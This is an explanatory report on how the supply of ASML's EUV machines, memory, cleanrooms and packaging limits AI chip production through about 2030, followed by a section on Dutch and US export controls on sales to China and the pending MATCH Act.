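The figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt could also change. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, forecasts that Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, will carry about four times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per processor. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips and sits beside the processor. Rubin Ultra also draws more power, so memory per gigawatt will rise less than fourfold. Later, 3D DRAM, which stacks the memory cells themselves, could sharply reduce passes per bit. Patel expects it to arrive around the end of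 the decade or early in the next.

Computing power can keep growing even if the number of gigawatts does not, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year, but also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which is closer to 30 percent a year. At these rates, a gigawatt of new chips in 2030 would have 2.8 to 3.8 times the computing power of a gigawatt of new chips in 2026.

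### How much of the capacity AI will get

Enverus, an energy data company, has a much lower forecast for 2030. Its base case in *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) is 25 gigawatts of AI chips, with a range of 18 to 35, up from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023. It estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of all EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30 percent in 2030.

Most of the difference comes from AI's share of the machines. Patel's 200 gigawatts is the output if every machine makes AI chips, and 30 percent of that is 60 gigawatts. The Enverus analyst Carson Kearl argues in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand* that AI's share is low because makers of phones, cars and consumer electronics have already claimed the existing capacity. If so, AI chip output can grow only as new machines arrive.

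Lower output per machine could explain much of the remaining gap between 60 and 25 gigawatts. At the 2022 average output per machine, 30 percent of 700 machines would print enough chips to draw about 36 gigawatts, just above the top of Enverus's range.

Patel and Enverus may also measure gigawatts differently. Patel counts the power that whole servers draw. If Enverus counts only the AI chips' own power, its 25 gigawatts would correspond to about 62 gigawatts of data centres, using Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 to include servers, networking and cooling. Such a difference seems likely, since 25 gigawatts is close to what Patel expected the United States alone to add in 2026.

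The two estimates are closer for the present. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts of 2026 would occupy 70 of about 300 machines, or 23 percent, which is within Enverus's range for 2025.

But a 30 percent AI share of EUV passes looks low for 2030. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Existing customers are already losing capacity that Kearl treats as committed. AI's share of all EUV passes will rise more slowly, partly because some phone chips are moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm process, which also uses EUV. Even so, if AI got half of all passes in 2030, EUV supply would support 100 gigawatts by Patel's figures, four times Enverus's base case.

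### What runs short first

Before 2028, other shortages probably limit AI chip production more than the supply of EUV machines does. Patel says the biggest bottleneck in 2026 and 2027 is cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers put their machines. Chipmakers can't install extra EUV machines until a cleanroom is ready, and a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre can take less than one.

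Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories. They expect that for two years it won't have enough cleanroom space to meet demand.

Memory may be in even shorter supply. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and Patel expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028. HBM worsens the shortage because it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4, which Rubin uses, takes nearly four times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM suppliers are effectively sold out and forecasts that the bottleneck will last through 2027.

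Sources disagree about how much advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, still limits production. Haubert called it the main near-term bottleneck in June 2026. Epoch AI dates the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, and Chiam and colleagues describe it as easing. Epoch AI and Chiam and colleagues seem to be right, because TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, according to the industry estimates Epoch AI uses, and other companies can do some of the packaging. TSMC also has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of 3 nm wafers can fill.

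Epoch AI's figures show that the supply of EUV machines did little to limit AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they could not do the same for HBM and packaging because they were already buying nearly all of the supply.

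EUV supply has tightened since then. In April 2026 Fouquet told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. By October ASML could not promise enough machines for 2027 or 2028. A late machine doesn't reduce output while its cleanroom is still under construction, so the shortage should matter most once the new factories open, around 2028, which fits Patel's date. Fouquet says in the *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* that chipmakers expect their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

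### Ways around the limit

Shifting wafers from phones to AI chips can increase AI chip production, but only by a limited amount. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would yield about 0.7 million more Rubin processors. Using Patel's figure for wafers per gigawatt, that quarter would supply about 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, and all the phone wafers would supply about 8.

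Memory production can also shift from consumer devices to AI. A 25 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80 percent of HBM demand in 2026. But HBM needs much more wafer capacity per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only a fifth to a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect a smaller fall of 10 to 15 percent, which they think memory makers have already planned for. Such shifts only increase AI's share of the EUV passes, and Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts is already based on AI getting all of them.

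Using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM would save wafers, but it would slow the processors, which would spend most of their time waiting for data. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack can move about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge can move at most 0.128.

Chipmakers could in principle make more AI chips by using older processes, because factories can make 7 nm chips with DUV machines alone. At 7 nm, DUV takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Patel thinks AI companies may become desperate enough to try this approach, but expects much worse performance. Older chips fit less computing on each piece of silicon, so more data has to move between chips, which is slow.

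As evidence, Patel notes that Nvidia's Blackwell can run some models about 20 times faster than its predecessor, Hopper. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because both chips use nearly the same process and most of the gain must come from better design and networking. A new 7 nm chip could include some of those improvements, but it would still use more power for the same work. Making 7 nm chips therefore makes most sense if electricity is easier to get than EUV machines.

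The other solution is to build more machines, and the potential return is large. Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of the $50 billion cost of the gigawatt data centre they supply. The machines can then print the chips for another gigawatt every year for a decade or more.

Some of that money is already moving up the supply chain. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's EUV machines. ASML has also negotiated higher prices with its main customers, which should begin to show in its results in 2027. Patel suggests that an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, but doubts that ASML would agree.

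More money can't speed up EUV machine production much in the short run. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, and new staff need long training. Suppliers also remember earlier slumps, and few believe that demand for AI chips will reach 200 gigawatts a year. Even so, ASML's plans exceeded Patel's March forecast within months. If the company can keep expanding at that pace, the EUV shortage could ease after 2028, but it is unlikely to ease sooner.

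## How do export controls limit China's access to ASML machines?

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines from ASML because it has had no Dutch licence to ship one to China since 2019. They can still buy some of ASML's DUV machines, which they have used to make 7 nm chips. The US Congress is close to passing a law that could block sales of most of those machines too.

### The rules so far

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export any EUV machine. The Netherlands granted one for a Chinese order in 2018, but it expired in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine. The Dutch government, under US pressure, did not renew it.

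The rules for DUV machines depend mainly on overlay, which measures how closely a machine can align one exposure with another. Good overlay lets a chipmaker build a fine pattern from several coarser ones, so it is a reasonable measure of how useful a DUV machine is for advanced chips.

The Dutch regulation of June 2023, in effect since 1 September that year, requires a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. This covers the NXT:2000i and every later model. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. That month, ASML also said it did not expect to receive any more licences to ship such machines to China.

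A US rule of October 2023 extended the controls to machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres. It covers the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i when the buyer is a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. US export rules normally apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up a certain share of its value. The US government lowered that share to zero for these machines, but made an exception for countries with their own export controls on them. The Netherlands introduced such controls on 7 September 2024, and ASML now applies to the Dutch government for licences to export them.

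| Machine | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|
| EUV, all models | Barred (no licence since 2019) |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence needed since September 2023, in practice barred since 2024 |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch licence needed since September 2024, available for factories that make older chips |
| Dry DUV (no water film) | Generally no Dutch licence needed, but US rules restrict some buyers |

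### Why sales to China rose

ASML's sales to China grew fastest in the years when the rules became stricter:

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12% | €1.4 billion |
| 2020 | 17% | €2.3 billion |
| 2021 | 15% | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | up to €10.8 billion |
| 2026 | about 20% expected | about €9 billion |

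The figures to 2024 come from ASML's annual reports. The 33 percent figure for 2025 comes from the Dutch technology site IO+, in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It may be China's share of machine sales alone, which tends to be higher than its share of all sales (41 percent compared with 36 percent in 2024). The 2026 value is a fifth of the €44 billion to €45 billion that ASML expects to sell.

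Much of the surge came from old orders. In 2021 and 2022 ASML had more orders than it could fill and delivered less than half of what its Chinese customers had ordered. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed their purchases in 2023, ASML used the free capacity to catch up. Chinese companies were also building many factories to make older kinds of chips, and they could still legally buy machines for those.

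The controls probably added to Chinese demand. The Dutch government published its first rule two months before it took effect, and ASML could ship under existing licences until the end of 2023, so buyers had good reason to order early. According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

By these figures, China's share of sales drops to 20 percent in 2026 mainly because sales to everyone else rise by more than 60 percent. Sales to China fall by less than a fifth.

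ASML's sales to China don't take EUV machines away from other customers, because the machines it sells there are DUV, which use different light sources and optics. Some engineers and suppliers work on both kinds, but blocking every DUV sale to China would do little to shorten the wait for EUV machines.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can, at best, print lines that repeat about every 76 nanometres. The finest wires in a typical 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nanometres, so a factory has to split the pattern in two. At 5 nm they repeat at less than 30 nanometres, so it has to split the pattern in four. The factory can expose each part separately, or print once and multiply the lines by depositing and etching extra material along their edges.

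Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV. TSMC made its first ones that way in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones by 2023. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made a newer Huawei phone processor on a denser process, though it was still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

At 7 nm, DUV can need 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, which means more work and more defects. If each of the 25 extra steps ruined 1 percent of the chips, together they would ruin 22 percent. Small misalignments between exposures also add up, so the overlay limits in the export rules matter more when a pattern is split into more exposures.

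The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm chips, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's main AI processor was close to 40 percent, double that of a year earlier. That improvement alone would double the number of working chips from the same number of wafers.

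SMIC probably gains more from better yield than from a few extra DUV machines, because the number of machines may not be the tightest limit on its output. An NXT:1980i is rated at about 275 wafers an hour. At half that speed, it makes 1.2 million passes a year, enough for about 35,000 7 nm wafers at 34 passes each. Thirty such machines could print roughly a million of these wafers a year if they did nothing else.

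Memory depends less on EUV. The American company Micron did not use EUV to make DRAM until its 2025 generation, so CXMT can also make some progress with DUV. But this gets harder with each new generation of DRAM.

### China's own EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine, which filled most of a factory floor, could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

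Even 2030 would be quick for a first working chip. ASML delivered its first two EUV demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers did not start volume production with EUV until about 2019. The Chinese team has the advantage of knowing which design works and of hiring people who have built it, but it still lacks a supplier like Zeiss, whose mirrors took decades to develop. Even after producing a first working chip, China would be far from matching the roughly 300 EUV machines at TSMC and the other chipmakers outside China. ASML's first models were also slow and often out of service.

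### The MATCH Act

The existing rules still give China access to the NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and ASML's help in running the machines it already has. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to restrict both the machines and the help. The version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would cover all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay". It would apply to all of China except existing factories that foreign companies own and operate there.

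The rules would be even stricter for factories that make advanced chips and for any factory belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese maker of chip equipment. These factories could not buy any equipment or receive any servicing that is subject to US export rules. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

The bill does not list dry DUV machines, but US officials could add them, or any other type of equipment that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This may be why the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

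The bill would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. US officials could extend that once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. After that, they would have to impose US controls on the ally's machines, for example by restricting what a manufacturer may do with essential American components. ASML is vulnerable to this because it makes its light sources in San Diego. The controls would lapse after five years.

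#### The case for it

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close the gap between American and allied rules. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) that Chinese chipmakers can buy equipment from the Netherlands and Japan that American companies may not sell them. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, says that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

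The servicing rules are probably the strongest part of the bill. A ban on new sales would take years to hurt companies that have stockpiled machines. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. That estimate depends on Chinese engineers being unable to learn to do the work themselves.

#### ASML's reply

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for DUV. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai start-up. As long as SMIC can buy an NXT:1980i, it has little commercial reason to rely on a worse Chinese machine.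 If sales were banned, the start-up would gain customers and the production experience it needs to improve.

The argument is weaker for EUV, because China has had no access since 2019 and is already spending heavily. For DUV, the bill would probably reduce China's chip output for some years and leave it with stronger equipment makers afterwards, so both sides could be right about different periods.

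ASML would also lose money. Dassen put the cost of a full servicing ban at 14 to 15 percent of revenue, according to IO+. That must include lost machine sales, because it comes to about €4.7 billion on 2025 figures. This is more than half of what ASML earned from upgrades and maintenance worldwide, and China can hardly account for that much. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that ASML's 2028 revenue would fall by 10 percent. ASML could limit the loss by selling some of the machines elsewhere, since demand for immersion DUV is strong.

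#### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. The Netherlands prefers to judge licences case by case. It has restricted ASML's exports three times since 2019, each time broadly as Washington wanted, so the dispute is about who sets the restrictions as well as how strict they should be.

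European critics also find the bill inconsistent, because the US has allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China. That complaint is somewhat weaker now that Congress plans to pass the MATCH Act together with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

China also objects, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The state-run People's Daily Online takes the same position as the Dutch on jurisdiction in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

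#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Support grew in November after a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to chip exports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting them, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

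Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often the US government grants permission.

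The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December. Congress aims to vote on the defence bill before its holiday recess, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has announced a direct appeal to its members, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a similar measure on AI chips removed from the defence bill. If the MATCH Act becomes law in December, the 150 days will end in May 2027, or in August with the full extension.
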